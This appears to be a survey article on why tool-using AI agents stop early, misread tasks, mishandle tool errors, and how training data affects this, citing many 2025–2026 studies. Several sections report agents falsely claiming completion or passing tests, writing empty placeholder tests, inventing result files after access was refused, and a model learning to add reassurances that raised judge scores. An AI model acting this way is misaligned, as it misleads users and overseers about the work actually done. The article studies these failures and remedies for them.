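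At least one developer trains its model on when to announce a tool call. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice assistant that may briefly tell the user it is starting work before it calls a tool. Its developers label each such turn by whether an announcement is required, optional or forbidden, and they penalize premature promises and repeated filler. They train the choice of action separately, so the model can't earn credit for a call merely by announcing it.

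## Why do models do less than the task asks?

A model that calls its tools may still leave much of the work undone. In *lazy interpretation*, it chooses the reading of the task that takes the least work, even though the instructions require more. "Lazy" describes the result, not the model's motives. In *early stopping*, the model makes some useful tool calls but ends the task before the work is done or delivered. Large closed models also stop early, in some tests more often than small open ones, and the causes differ from model to model.

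Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "fill in the missing unit tests and run the suite". A unit test is a short piece of code that checks one function. The agent can fall short in several ways:

| Shortfall | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Describing the work | A list of tests worth writing, but no new code |
| Doing only the first item | Tests for one function out of four |
| Writing placeholders | Test functions with names but no checks inside |
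| Stopping before delivery | Finished tests in a scratch file that never reach the project |
| Declaring success without a check | A message that all tests pass, although the agent never ran them |

A placeholder is easy to miss, because a test that checks nothing still passes when the suite runs:

```python
def test_expired_token_is_rejected():
    pass  # TODO: add the check
```

Similar shortfalls occur in other kinds of work. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max stopped four turns into a multi-stage research task with a hypothesis but no experiment, and ended with "Ready for your next instruction." *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) asked GPT-4o for a list of eight items and got five. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, Qwen3.6 said its web-research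 agent was complete and validated and that every citation resolved. One round earlier, the judge had reported no matching citations.

### When doing less is reasonable

Models sometimes return less than the user wanted because the request can fairly be read as asking for less. Landgraf, in *Four failure modes you'll hit running a local LLM*, describes an editor with a command for adding a section to a document. Gemma 4 26B A4B returned only the new section, three sentences long, and the editor replaced the whole document with it. Claude and GPT-5 return the full document by default, but a request to add a section doesn't obviously ask for that. Landgraf's remedy was to tell the model in the prompt to return the full document.

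Vague requests are common in real use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to the agent's work. The agent had misread the request in 27% of these episodes, and the developer had left out something important in 44% of those misreadings. One agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages.

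An agent can ask instead of guessing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying a vague goal would raise task completion by 15.4 points on average. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses (the software around a model) than between models, so the choice of harness may matter more here. Asking is also better than silence. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on vague instructions for managing servers, and it counts questions, refusals, postponements and empty replies separately when an agent doesn't act.

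A programmer's trial of nearly the same unit-test task suggests how much the scope of a request can matter. In *Can a 35B local model write your unit tests?*, five open-weight models worked on a login service with 77 passing tests and four marked gaps, on a 128 GB MacBook. In two and a half minutes, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B brought the total to 88 passing tests, one more than the reference solution. The programmer then removed the markers and asked the model to find the gaps itself and stop when it would approve the change. It wrote 20 tests and stopped with three of them failing. Qwen3.6-27B also completed the marked version, but on the unmarked version it reached the 60-minute limit with seven failing tests and no final report. These are single runs, and the unmarked version also involved more work.

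An agent should stop if it can't continue without help. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions hold. By that definition, an agent that correctly reports that it has no permission to edit a file has stopped too early.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish giving up early from being unable to continue without help. They took solvable repair tasks and added obstacles, such as a read-only source folder. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help. An agent should stop at that step or soon after. Across eight models, agents reached this step in 98.6% of the runs that needed help, yet about a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. Giving the agents a tool for requesting human help cut that share from 34.0% to 6.7%, but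 it made almost no difference for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool.

The remaining possibility is that the model lacks the skill. One way to test this is to change only the instructions and see whether the same model then does the work.

### How runs ended on the hardest planning tasks

Karmakar and Chatterjee sorted the runs in their long-planning tier by how they ended. A run counts as stopping early if the model made at least two successful tool calls and then quit. It counts as planning without acting if the model made at most one call.

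| Outcome | GPT-5 (%) | Gemma 4 26B A4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10 | 0 |
| Stopped early | 39 | 23 |
| Planned without acting | 24 | 0 |
| Completed part of the task | 18 | 0 |
| Ran out of steps | 8 | 41 |
| Invented a tool | 0 | 36 |

Early stopping is not limited to small models. GPT-5 stopped early or planned without acting in 63% of its runs, although it had steps left. Gemma more often kept going until it ran out of steps, or called tools that didn't exist.

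Gemma may also have stopped early more often than the table shows. The classifier checks first for invented tools, then for runs that used up their steps, and only then for early stopping, so a run in which Gemma invented a tool and then stopped early is counted under invented tools. The samples are also small, with 45 runs for GPT-5 and 125 for Gemma on the same five tasks.

The early-stopping label isn't fully reliable either. Karmakar and Chatterjee apply it to most of GPT-5's failures on a summary task that required no tools and allowed only one step, which hardly fits their definition of early stopping.

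### Waiting for a user who isn't there

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents can build a complete Python library from a written specification, starting with an empty folder. It has 104 tasks, with no limit on turns and no user to answer questions. An agent is supposed to call a `finish` tool when done, and the benchmark counts a call before the hundredth turn as an early stop.

| Model | Called `finish` early (%) | Never called `finish` (%) | Tests passed (%) |
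|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1.9 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 84.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 49.0 | 46.2 | 13.8 |

According to *NL2Repo-Bench*, GPT-5 tended to stop partway and wait for the user. This left the library unfinished, though waiting is sensible when someone is there to reply. The middle column may overstate the problem, because a model that finished the library and said so in plain text would also never have called the tool.

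The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B averaged 70 turns, while the ordinary version averaged 213 and passed more tests (17.9%). *NL2Repo-Bench* suggests that the reasoning version concluded in its written reasoning that the code worked, and so skipped real tests. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two versions also differ in their training. More turns also don't guarantee a better result. Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns and passed 22.7% of the tests, about the same as GPT-5 did with 78 turns.

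### Instructions that helped and instructions that hurt

Karmakar and Chatterjee tried several changes to reduce these failures. In one, they told models assembling a bundle of purchases that they must call `submit_decision`, the tool for handing in an answer. Ministral 3 8B went from succeeding in 0 of 5 runs to succeeding in all 5. It already had the skill to do the task. In the earlier runs, it had made the right calls but written its answer as text instead of submitting it.

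The same instruction did not help Gemma 4 26B A4B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, which all stayed at 0 of 5. They failed before they had an answer to submit.

Doubling the step limit raised GPT-5's successes on this task from 1 of 9 runs to 4 of 9. On the other nine tasks in the two hardest tiers, GPT-5 always stopped before using any of the extra steps, so the higher limit didn't help.

The most surprising result came from a prompt that divided the work into planning, execution and submission. It lowered the overall pass rate of all four models tested:

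| Model | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | −5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | −6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | −14 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −33 |

The prompt told the models not to call any tools while planning. Ministral 3 8B followed this instruction, but then answered in prose without ever starting the execution phase. The harness may be part of the cause. If a reply without a tool call ends the run, a reply containing only the requested plan would end it before execution. Repeating the test in a harness that automatically continues after the plan would show how much of the loss comes from this conflict.

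### Is it a habit of single replies?

Chat training rewards one good reply, so a model may treat a well-written answer as the end of the job. That would explain Ministral's unsubmitted answers, GPT-5's pauses for a user and Qwen3.7-Max's offer to await further instructions, but not Gemma's runs, many of which continued until the steps ran out. None of these studies varied the amount of chat training, so the link is only inferred from the models' behaviour.

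Coding agents can also keep working after they have solved the task. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that in successful runs, a median of 35–60% of the steps came after the agent had first produced a correct fix. Agents spent about half or more of those extra steps checking their work. Some checking is necessary, because an agent doesn't know its fix is correct until it has checked. But the extra steps take time on a slow home machine, and a remedy for early stopping could add more of them.

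### Do models learn to sound finished?

A judge who sees only the final message may reward a confident claim of success, and the errors in agents' reports do tend to overstate success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated the success of the work. In *AgentSWE*, all nine final reports that contradicted the record claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion contradicted it.

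This lean has other explanations. An admission of failure is hard to contradict. The 339 claims all come from cases where a user objected and the agent conceded, and users are more likely to object to a false claim of success than to excessive modesty. The sessions are also weak evidence about small models, since Claude models wrote most of the replies.

Yang and colleagues cite more direct evidence about rewards from Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to simulate the results of an agent's tool calls. During training, it began adding assurances of success to those results, which raised the judge's scores without making the simulation more accurate. Rewards can therefore teach a model to write reassuring text, although this model was simulating an environment and not reporting on its own work. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and claims of completion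 over honest reports, but they didn't test this.

### Length limits and lost instructions

A limit on output length can't explain every short answer. When Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis, it wrote 326 words. It wrote 988 when they added an instruction to be exhaustive, so it could produce nearly the full length. However, they also raised the randomness setting and report only one answer for each version.

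Limits do matter in other cases, such as the planning runs in which Gemma used up all its steps. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that models did worse with incomplete reasoning than with none, so capping reasoning tightly may be worse than turning it off.

A model can also appear to stop early when a software limit has cut it off. *Darkmux Genesis II* describes long sessions that ended in the middle of a reply, without the final report. The programmer, who also ran the unit-test trial, spent a week looking for the fault in his prompts. The harness had assumed a larger context window than the server had loaded, and correcting one number fixed the problem. Before blaming the model for a missing report, a user can compare the two context sizes and check whether the last reply is complete.

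Forgotten instructions seem to be a minor cause. Tang and colleagues attribute only 4% of their episodes to lost context, compared with 36% to a failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. These shares are rough because the model that assigned the causes agreed with human experts only 72% of the time. Ma and Liu also found that chat models kept track of 12 facts and rules unexpectedly well during conversations of up to 200 turns filled with distracting text.

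Those conversations fit in the context window, but on a home machine the harness may have to delete or summarize old text. In *Darkmux Genesis II*, a small model summarized a session that contained four planted details, and the summary kept only the one phrased as a rule. This was a single test, but it suggests that forgetting gets worse once the harness compresses the history.

### Checking the work before the loop ends

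When the model's own signal ends the loop, a run can stop before the task is done. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives an example from a phone-support task in which the connection had to reach 200 megabits per second. The model signaled that the task was done at 27.5, and the run ended.

The researchers also tested nine models on unfinished tasks after removing a necessary tool and assigning the remaining step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some models may have meant only that their own part was complete, so instructions should specify whether "done" means the agent's part or the whole task.

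Requiring a special completion marker is not an easy fix. In another test by Wang and colleagues, agents that had to write such a marker had a task completion rate 13 points lower than agents whose loop ended at the first reply without a tool call. Only 1.6% of the runs that required a marker ended in a premature claim of completion, but 22.7% ended because the marker was missing. The two setups also had different instructions, so the ending rule may not account for the whole difference.

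*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes a stricter approach, in which the agent must link every required answer to the tool result that supports it. A program then checks that the result exists, concerns the right item and date, and leads to the stated answer. If anything is missing, the loop continues.

Liu compared this evidence check with an ordinary controller on synthetic data tasks. When the agent started from unfinished work, the ordinary controller let it stop without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs, while the evidence check never did. Across finished and unfinished starting points, the agent reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs with the check and 92 without it. The check added about one turn and 4,650 tokens per run. Using a language model to review the full record worked less well, as it allowed 18 unsupported endings and rejected 21 of 66 runs that were already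 complete.

The evidence check needs a list of requirements written in advance. For the unit-test request, a harness could require a real check in every marked gap and a passing run of the suite after the last edit. A request to "improve the tests" doesn't include one, so someone still has to decide how much improvement is enough.

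## What do models do after a tool call fails?

When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the history, and the model chooses what to do next. Very small models tend to repeat the call that just failed. Many models of 7 to 35 billion parameters tend to give up even when a second try would work. Models of all sizes sometimes report a result they never obtained.

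### The possible next moves

The model can repeat the call, repair it, switch to another tool, give up and tell the user, or claim a success that didn't happen. The right choice depends on the error. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Right next move |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | The service is briefly unavailable | Repeat the same call |
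| Fixable | A required text field is empty | Repair the call |
| Permanent | The service requires a token the agent doesn't have | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | The file doesn't exist | Try another path or another tool, or ask |

Retrying can be unsafe even after a temporary error. A payment may have gone through before the connection timed out, and a second call would then pay twice.

### Why very small models repeat themselves

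*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measures whether an error message makes a model less likely to repeat a failed call. It tests six models of 0.135 to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan made each failing call by breaking a correct one, for example by misspelling the tool's name, so repeating it could never succeed.

Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to a call's tokens yields the probability that it will write that exact call, without any need to generate text. Gumaan calculated this before and after the failure entered the history, and compared the logarithms:

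```
change = log P(failed call | history with the failure)
       − log P(failed call | history before the attempt)
```

A useful error message should make this number negative. It was positive for all six models, averaging 17.4, or about 1 per token, so each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as likely on average.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. Among these four, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the failure. For individual models, the probability after the failure ranged from 0.25 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.88 for the smallest model.

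Most of the increase came from the models copying the visible text of the call. When Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral "Call recorded.", 83% of the increase remained. In two models that Gumaan tested further, neither a more detailed error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference.

Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase. That figure refers to the logarithm of the probability, so it doesn't mean that 76% of repeats disappeared. To count actual repeats, Gumaan let a model with 0.5 billion parameters work on 24 tasks:

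| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 10 | 31 |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 14 | 24 |
| Replaced the call with a description | 8 | 16 |
| Deleted the call and the error | 8 | 80 |
| Kept both, but blocked exact repeats | 10 | 8 |

Deleting the failure from the history led to the most repetition. The model always picked its most likely token, so the same history produced the same call again. Some randomness in the output would weaken this effect.

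Reducing repeated calls didn't lead to more solved tasks. In one run, the model made the same faulty call five times in a row. When the software blocked exact repeats, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The model also wrote prose in 18% of the places where it should have made a call, and changing how the harness records failures doesn't fix that.

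### Larger models often give up

Gumaan's largest model is smaller than those most people run as agents, but Woo and colleagues tested more typical sizes. In their first experiment, a read-only tool failed in 60 invented scenarios, and they recorded whether the model's next move was right. The table shows the results when the error appeared in its usual place, as the tool's response.

| Model | Repeated after a temporary error (%) | Repaired a fixable call (%) | Stopped after a permanent error (%) |
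|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 48 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 98 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 13 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 80 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 | 38 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42 | 33 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 23 | 100 |

Two of these models each respond in nearly the same way to every error. Llama 3.1 8B retries the call even when the error message shows that a retry can't work, while Qwen3-8B gives up even when a retry would work. A test with only one kind of error would therefore make either model look very good or very bad, depending on the error. Size helps little here, since the two 32-billion-parameter models also gave up on most temporary errors.

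Copying seems to matter much less at these sizes. In a second experiment, Woo and colleagues gave the models a note that described the failure and the right response, and either kept the failed call in the history or removed it. Removing it lowered the share of correct moves by 2 to 4 percentage points. The note may have hidden some tendency to copy, because it told the models what to do. But Kraishan found little exact repetition, with three or more identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of runs with a fault. Gumaan's result, though good evidence about tiny models, is therefore weak evidence about a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card.

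The harness's instructions probably affect how readily a model gives up. Woo and colleagues used no general instructions in these scenarios. In ToolBench-X, where the instructions tell the model to retry a failed tool or use another one, models retried the same tool after 44% to 76% of first failures and stopped after fewer than 12%.

### Unreliable tools and model size

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks, most of which use four tools. Each task contains one of five kinds of fault. A tool may crash, lose part of the request, return its answer in an unexpected format, behave differently from its description, or conflict with another source. Every task can still be solved, and the model has ten rounds to find the answer.

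| Model | All tasks (%) | Tool crashes (%) | Request damaged (%) | Unexpected format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite (closed) | 51 | 46 | 35 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 45 | 36 | 28 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reasoning on | 42 | 36 | 30 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 41 | 33 | 27 | 66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40 | 31 | 24 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reasoning off | 37 | 29 | 23 | 57 |

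The consumer-sized models scored close to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and far above the much larger Kimi K2.6, which scored 21%. But when Qwen3-30B-A3B failed, it was more likely than GPT-5.4 to keep calling tools without recovering (about 79% of its failures, compared with 63%).

Tian and colleagues argue that models struggle mainly to diagnose what went wrong. On a sample of 200 tasks, telling a model what was wrong with the tools after it had failed raised its success rate by 26 to 36 points. Ten extra rounds without this hint added only 4 to 12 points. However, models without the hint were allowed only one retry per failed tool, so some of the benefit may have come from permission to retry more often.

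Smaller models did much worse on ToolMaze, another benchmark with faulty tools. Woo and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two larger ones, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With working tools, the small models passed 61% of tasks and the larger ones 83%. When a tool failed temporarily, those rates fell to 3% and 45%. The larger models ran only the first half of the tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Models of 30 billion parameters may cope better than models of 8 billion, and ToolBench-X's explicit instruction to retry may also have helped the models tested there.

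### Errors that don't announce themselves

Some tools fail without an error message. Kraishan compared these failures with ordinary ones by making a tool fail once during each of 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The experiment included 1,920 runs across six models, which were the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. A judging model decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

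| Fault | Treated as a problem (%) | Same final state as a run without a fault (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 63 |
| Timeout | 92 | 60 |
| Missing tool | 91 | 40 |
| Renamed parameter | 91 | 59 |
| Plausible wrong value | 59 | 60 |

Agents reported a problem in 27% of cases where the tool had worked (first row), so 59% overstates how well they detect wrong values. Two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63% of the time, and recovery was clearly below that baseline only when the tool was missing.

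The last column understates the harm done by the wrong values. The fault Kraishan introduced changed what the agent read but not the underlying data, so an agent could tell the user a false account balance and still count as recovered.

The reasoning versions of the agents noticed faults 9 points less often than the ordinary versions and changed their next action 10 points more often, with no detectable difference in recovery. Kraishan also instructed the two Claude models to check every result, but this didn't help them notice wrong values.

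Two of these three model families are closed or far too large for a home machine. When Woo and colleagues reran the tasks, their small models matched 80% of the correct final state after announced errors, and the larger ones matched 77%. This measure is lenient because it includes the parts of the state that the fault did not affect.

### Claiming an outcome that never happened

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested only the last step, the report to the user. Each of its 100 tasks gave the model a request and a record of a tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run, and the model wrote a reply. Human reviewers marked the reply as a false success if it claimed an action or result that the record didn't support.

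The study compared three sets of instructions. The first called for an accurate and helpful reply. The second also prohibited unsupported claims. The third required a report with four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Model | False success, ordinary instructions (%) | With a ban on unsupported claims (%) | With the four-field report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
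| Ministral 8B | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Amazon Nova Micro (closed) | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| All six | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

The four-field report almost eliminated false claims and raised the share of useful replies from 75% to 99%. Small models were not consistently worse, since Llama 3.1 8B did best under ordinary instructions and Claude Sonnet 5 did worst.

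These rates are probably much higher than a typical user would see, because a fifth of the tasks pressed the model to choose an answer and another fifth pressed it to conceal the failure. Among the three larger models, false success reached 85% on the forced-choice tasks but was near zero on the neutral ones. Zhu and colleagues also included no tasks where the tool had succeeded, so they couldn't check whether the report format makes models too cautious about real successes.

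However, a model can invent results without being asked to hide anything. Woo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B six coding tasks that required data from a service, which refused access. In 5 of 12 runs, the agent still wrote a result file, whose contents it must have made up. The tasks did create some pressure to do this, because they called for a file that passed a set of tests.

### Better messages, tolerant parsing or training?

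These remedies address different failures. A better error message helps most when the model can't identify the problem in its own call. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studied servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Many of the servers' error messages are written for people. One gives a terminal command to run, which an agent without a terminal can't do.

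The researchers tested different messages on five OpenAI models, which could use only the tools of each task:

| Failure | Message | Tasks recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login | Cause only | 82 |
| Expired login | Cause and a terminal command | 45 |
| Expired login | Cause and the name of the login tool | 84 |
| Too many requests | "Operation failed." | 59 |
| Too many requests | Cause only | 5 |
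| Too many requests | Cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6 |
| Too many requests | Cause, a short wait and the call to repeat | 88 |

An accurate error message can be worse than a vague one if it gives the model a reason to stop. The test favored models that ignored the limit, because an immediate retry always worked. When the mistake was in the call itself, such as a missing field, no message changed recovery by more than four points. Gumaan found the same with tiny models, but none of these studies tested error wording as carefully on typical home models.

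Woo and colleagues provide the best evidence for those models. Their software recognizes common errors and adds a new user message with the right next step. On ToolMaze, it raised success after announced errors by 14 points for the small models and 11 for the large ones. It gave correct advice for only 30% of the errors, so better recognition could help more. The software made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

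Recovery advice can also be useless or harmful. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared it with a neutral reminder in three settings. The success rate with advice was 8 points lower in one, the same in another, and 1 point higher in the third. A revised version of the advice helped GPT-4o mini, while the stronger models already recovered without it.

Tolerant parsing handles calls that the model got nearly right. It can produce large gains without improving the model, as the server changes did in the database study. Woo and colleagues saw a similar effect on Kraishan's tasks. Llama 3.1 8B matched 81–85% of the correct final state on their own serving program, but only 34–41% on three common programs, which failed to parse its calls or rejected its history. The programs also stored the weights differently, but the run errors suggest that the software was the main cause.

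A parser can't repair a call whose content is wrong. Bozoğlan and colleagues could make their database server accept a misplaced field, but a report that cites a nonexistent result is still wrong.

The parser is the first thing for a home user to check, because neither error messages nor training can help if the software discards a correct call. Clear error messages about logins, limits and permissions are the next easiest improvement. Training takes the most resources but may have the largest effect on the model's choices. Kraishan cites a 2025 study, PALADIN, in which training on recovery raised the recovery rate from 24% to 90%. PALADIN used tools that failed with errors, though, so its result doesn't show that training can teach a model to check a plausible but wrong value. A harness can catch some of those values with simple rules, such as rejecting a fuel level higher than the tank's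 capacity.

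## What training data would close the gap?

To change the choices a model makes, a developer needs training data in which the model acts, reads the results and finishes a task. Better error messages and tolerant parsers don't change those choices. Such training data has improved small models at several stages of training, sometimes by more than ten points on long tasks. There is much less evidence on data aimed at one fault, such as early stopping. Some small models also got worse at certain tasks after imitating recorded runs.

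### Agent data before post-training

*No Second Run* compared two base models and suggested that fine-tuning can't fully make up for a lack of agent trajectories in pretraining, but the models differed in all their pretraining data, not just the agent trajectories. Two other teams each added agent data late in the pretraining of a single model, which makes the effect of that data easier to see.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report, describes an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Russian company Yandex. The model has 80 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token. At 4 bits, its weights would take about 40 GB and fit on a 64 GB laptop. After general pretraining on 17.5 trillion tokens and some training on longer texts, Yandex added a final stage of training on harder material.

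In the team's first experiments, this stage contained difficult reasoning problems but no tool use. The team then gave the resulting Yandex model and the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the same short round of fine-tuning on agent tasks. The Yandex model did much worse on most agent benchmarks, so practice at reasoning had not made it a good agent. Adding recorded tool use to the final stage narrowed the gap substantially, and the model matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. In later reinforcement learning, it also trained more stably and reached a higher level than a version without the tool data.

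The team published no figures for these comparisons, but it measured the effect of the whole final stage, with reasoning and tool use together. Both columns below show results after the same fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Without the final stage (%) | With the final stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| τ²-bench | 69.1 | 73.8 |
| VitaBench (everyday services) | 15.7 | 23.6 |
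| SWE-bench Verified | 31.0 | 54.2 |

The stage hardly changed the Berkeley score, but it raised the score on real software bugs by 23 points. We can't tell from the table how much of that gain came from the tool data.

*Youtu-LLM* (2025) better isolates the effect of agent data, in a model with only 2 billion parameters. Its developers at Tencent ended pretraining with a stage of mostly agent trajectories, covering coding, web research, mathematics and general tool use. They then applied the same post-training to versions with and without this stage.

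| Benchmark | Without agent stage (%) | With agent stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 31.1 | 33.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| τ²-bench | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 3 | 59.3 | 58.0 |

Again, the largest gain was in fixing software bugs. The Berkeley score fell slightly, so a developer who judged the data by that leaderboard alone might have discarded it. The version without the agent stage seems to have had less training overall, so extra training of any kind may explain part of the gain. Even with the agent stage, the model failed to fix more than four out of five bugs.

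### Where the recorded runs come from

A developer usually gets trajectories by having a stronger model attempt tasks in a harness and recording everything. The tasks need an environment that responds to the model's actions. For part of its data, the Yandex team generated small databases with tools for finding, creating, changing and deleting records, along with tasks and grading rules. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, took about 13 steps on the easy tasks and 27 on the hard ones. Adding tasks in new subject areas improved the trained model more than adding similar tasks in areas already covered.

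The team also built long search tasks backwards. A program started from a web page, found a name on it, searched for another page about that name, and repeated this up to ten times. It then wrote one question that could be answered only by retracing the chain, which should take at least eight searches. Two very large open-weight models correctly answered about 40% of these questions. Adding 10,000 such questions, with recorded attempts, improved Yandex's score on a difficult search benchmark by about three points.

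Recorded runs contain many faults that a model shouldn't imitate. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open 7-billion-parameter model from Zhongguancun Academy and its sister institute, describes how the developers filtered 34,269 recorded software tasks. They removed 3,067 runs that contained private file paths, 254 with text that looked like a password or key, and 34 whose final message still described work in progress. They also dropped 900 runs that were too long, which left 30,014.

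They filtered more heavily where the agent could read and edit code but not run it, keeping 30,000 of 318,115 runs. They kept a run only if the agent changed the code and never claimed that an unrun test had passed. Both sets of checks matter because a model that imitates unfinished runs or invented test results practises the faults described earlier.

Software can check that every call has a matching result, but judging whether the agent did the work well is harder. *NeoHorse-1* (2026), which presents two models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, used a judging model to rate each run on whether the agent reached the goal, followed instructions, used tools sensibly, stayed consistent with the evidence, recovered from errors and ended properly. The judge had to cite specific events in the run, and missing evidence never counted as a pass.

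A successful run can also be useless for training if the model didn't make the tool calls. For *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) collected runs from a competition between shopping agents. In many of them, ordinary code chose and made the tool calls, and the language model only classified products or narrated the result. The researchers kept only the runs in which the model had made the calls itself.

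### Which words the model learns to produce

Before training, the developer has to turn each run into the exact string the model will see in use. *NeoHorse-1* makes one training example from each user request and everything the agent did in response. Each example keeps earlier requests, calls and results as context but omits the model's reasoning from earlier requests, because the Qwen3.5 chat template also omits it.

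The model then learns to predict only some of the tokens in this string. A mask, m, is 1 for the tokens it should learn to produce and 0 for all others, and training minimizes:

```
loss = − Σ m(t) × log P(token t | all earlier tokens)  /  Σ m(t)
```

For the request to read test.txt, the mask would look like this:

| Part of the string | m |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | 0 |
| The user's question | 0 |
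| The model's reasoning, if any | 1 |
| The call to `read_file` and the marker that ends the model's output | 1 |
| The tool's result ("milk, eggs, bread") | 0 |
| The answer and the marker that ends the turn | 1 |

The loss mask excludes tool results, so the model reads them but isn't trained to produce them. Without the mask, it would be trained to write the contents of files it hadn't opened. The end markers are left unmasked because the model has to learn to stop after a call and wait for the result.

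The string used in training must match the one the harness will build. *ZGCM-1* reports that agents did substantially worse when the training examples and the real environment differed in details such as tool definitions or the placement of results. Yandex advises anyone who trains its model further to keep the released chat template. A mismatch in training can therefore cause the same kind of trouble as a wrong template on the server, but a home user can't fix it by changing a setting.

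The loss formula gives every unmasked token the same weight. If a call consists of a three-token tool name and a 300-token file, the tool name makes up about 1% of the tokens in the loss. *AgentFlux* (2025) addresses this imbalance by training the model to choose a tool separately from training it to write the arguments.

When the agent makes a bad call and then repairs it, the run is valuable training data because it contains a recovery. But the model will also learn to imitate the bad call unless the developer masks it.

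### What imitation has done for small models

The NeoHorse developers started from Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, both small enough for an ordinary gaming card. They trained on recorded runs in an order that gradually added more demanding requests. They also developed a method in which a teacher model corrects the student's own output. Their results on five agent benchmarks and on average were:

| Benchmark | 4B before (%) | 4B after (%) | 9B before (%) | 9B after (%) |
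|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 21.5 | 32.0 | 31.3 | 42.3 |
| WorkBuddy Bench (office work) | 24.6 | 34.4 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| PinchBench (personal assistants) | 71.2 | 77.3 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| τ²-bench | 84.3 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | 61.0 | 61.8 | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | 58.9 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 69.0 |

The trained 4-billion-parameter model almost caught up with the original 9-billion-parameter one. These are good results for models that had already received Qwen's full post-training, but they probably overstate the method's benefit a little. The developers did the testing themselves and ran VitaBench and PinchBench only once each. They also ran PinchBench in OpenSquilla, one of the harnesses that had supplied the training data.

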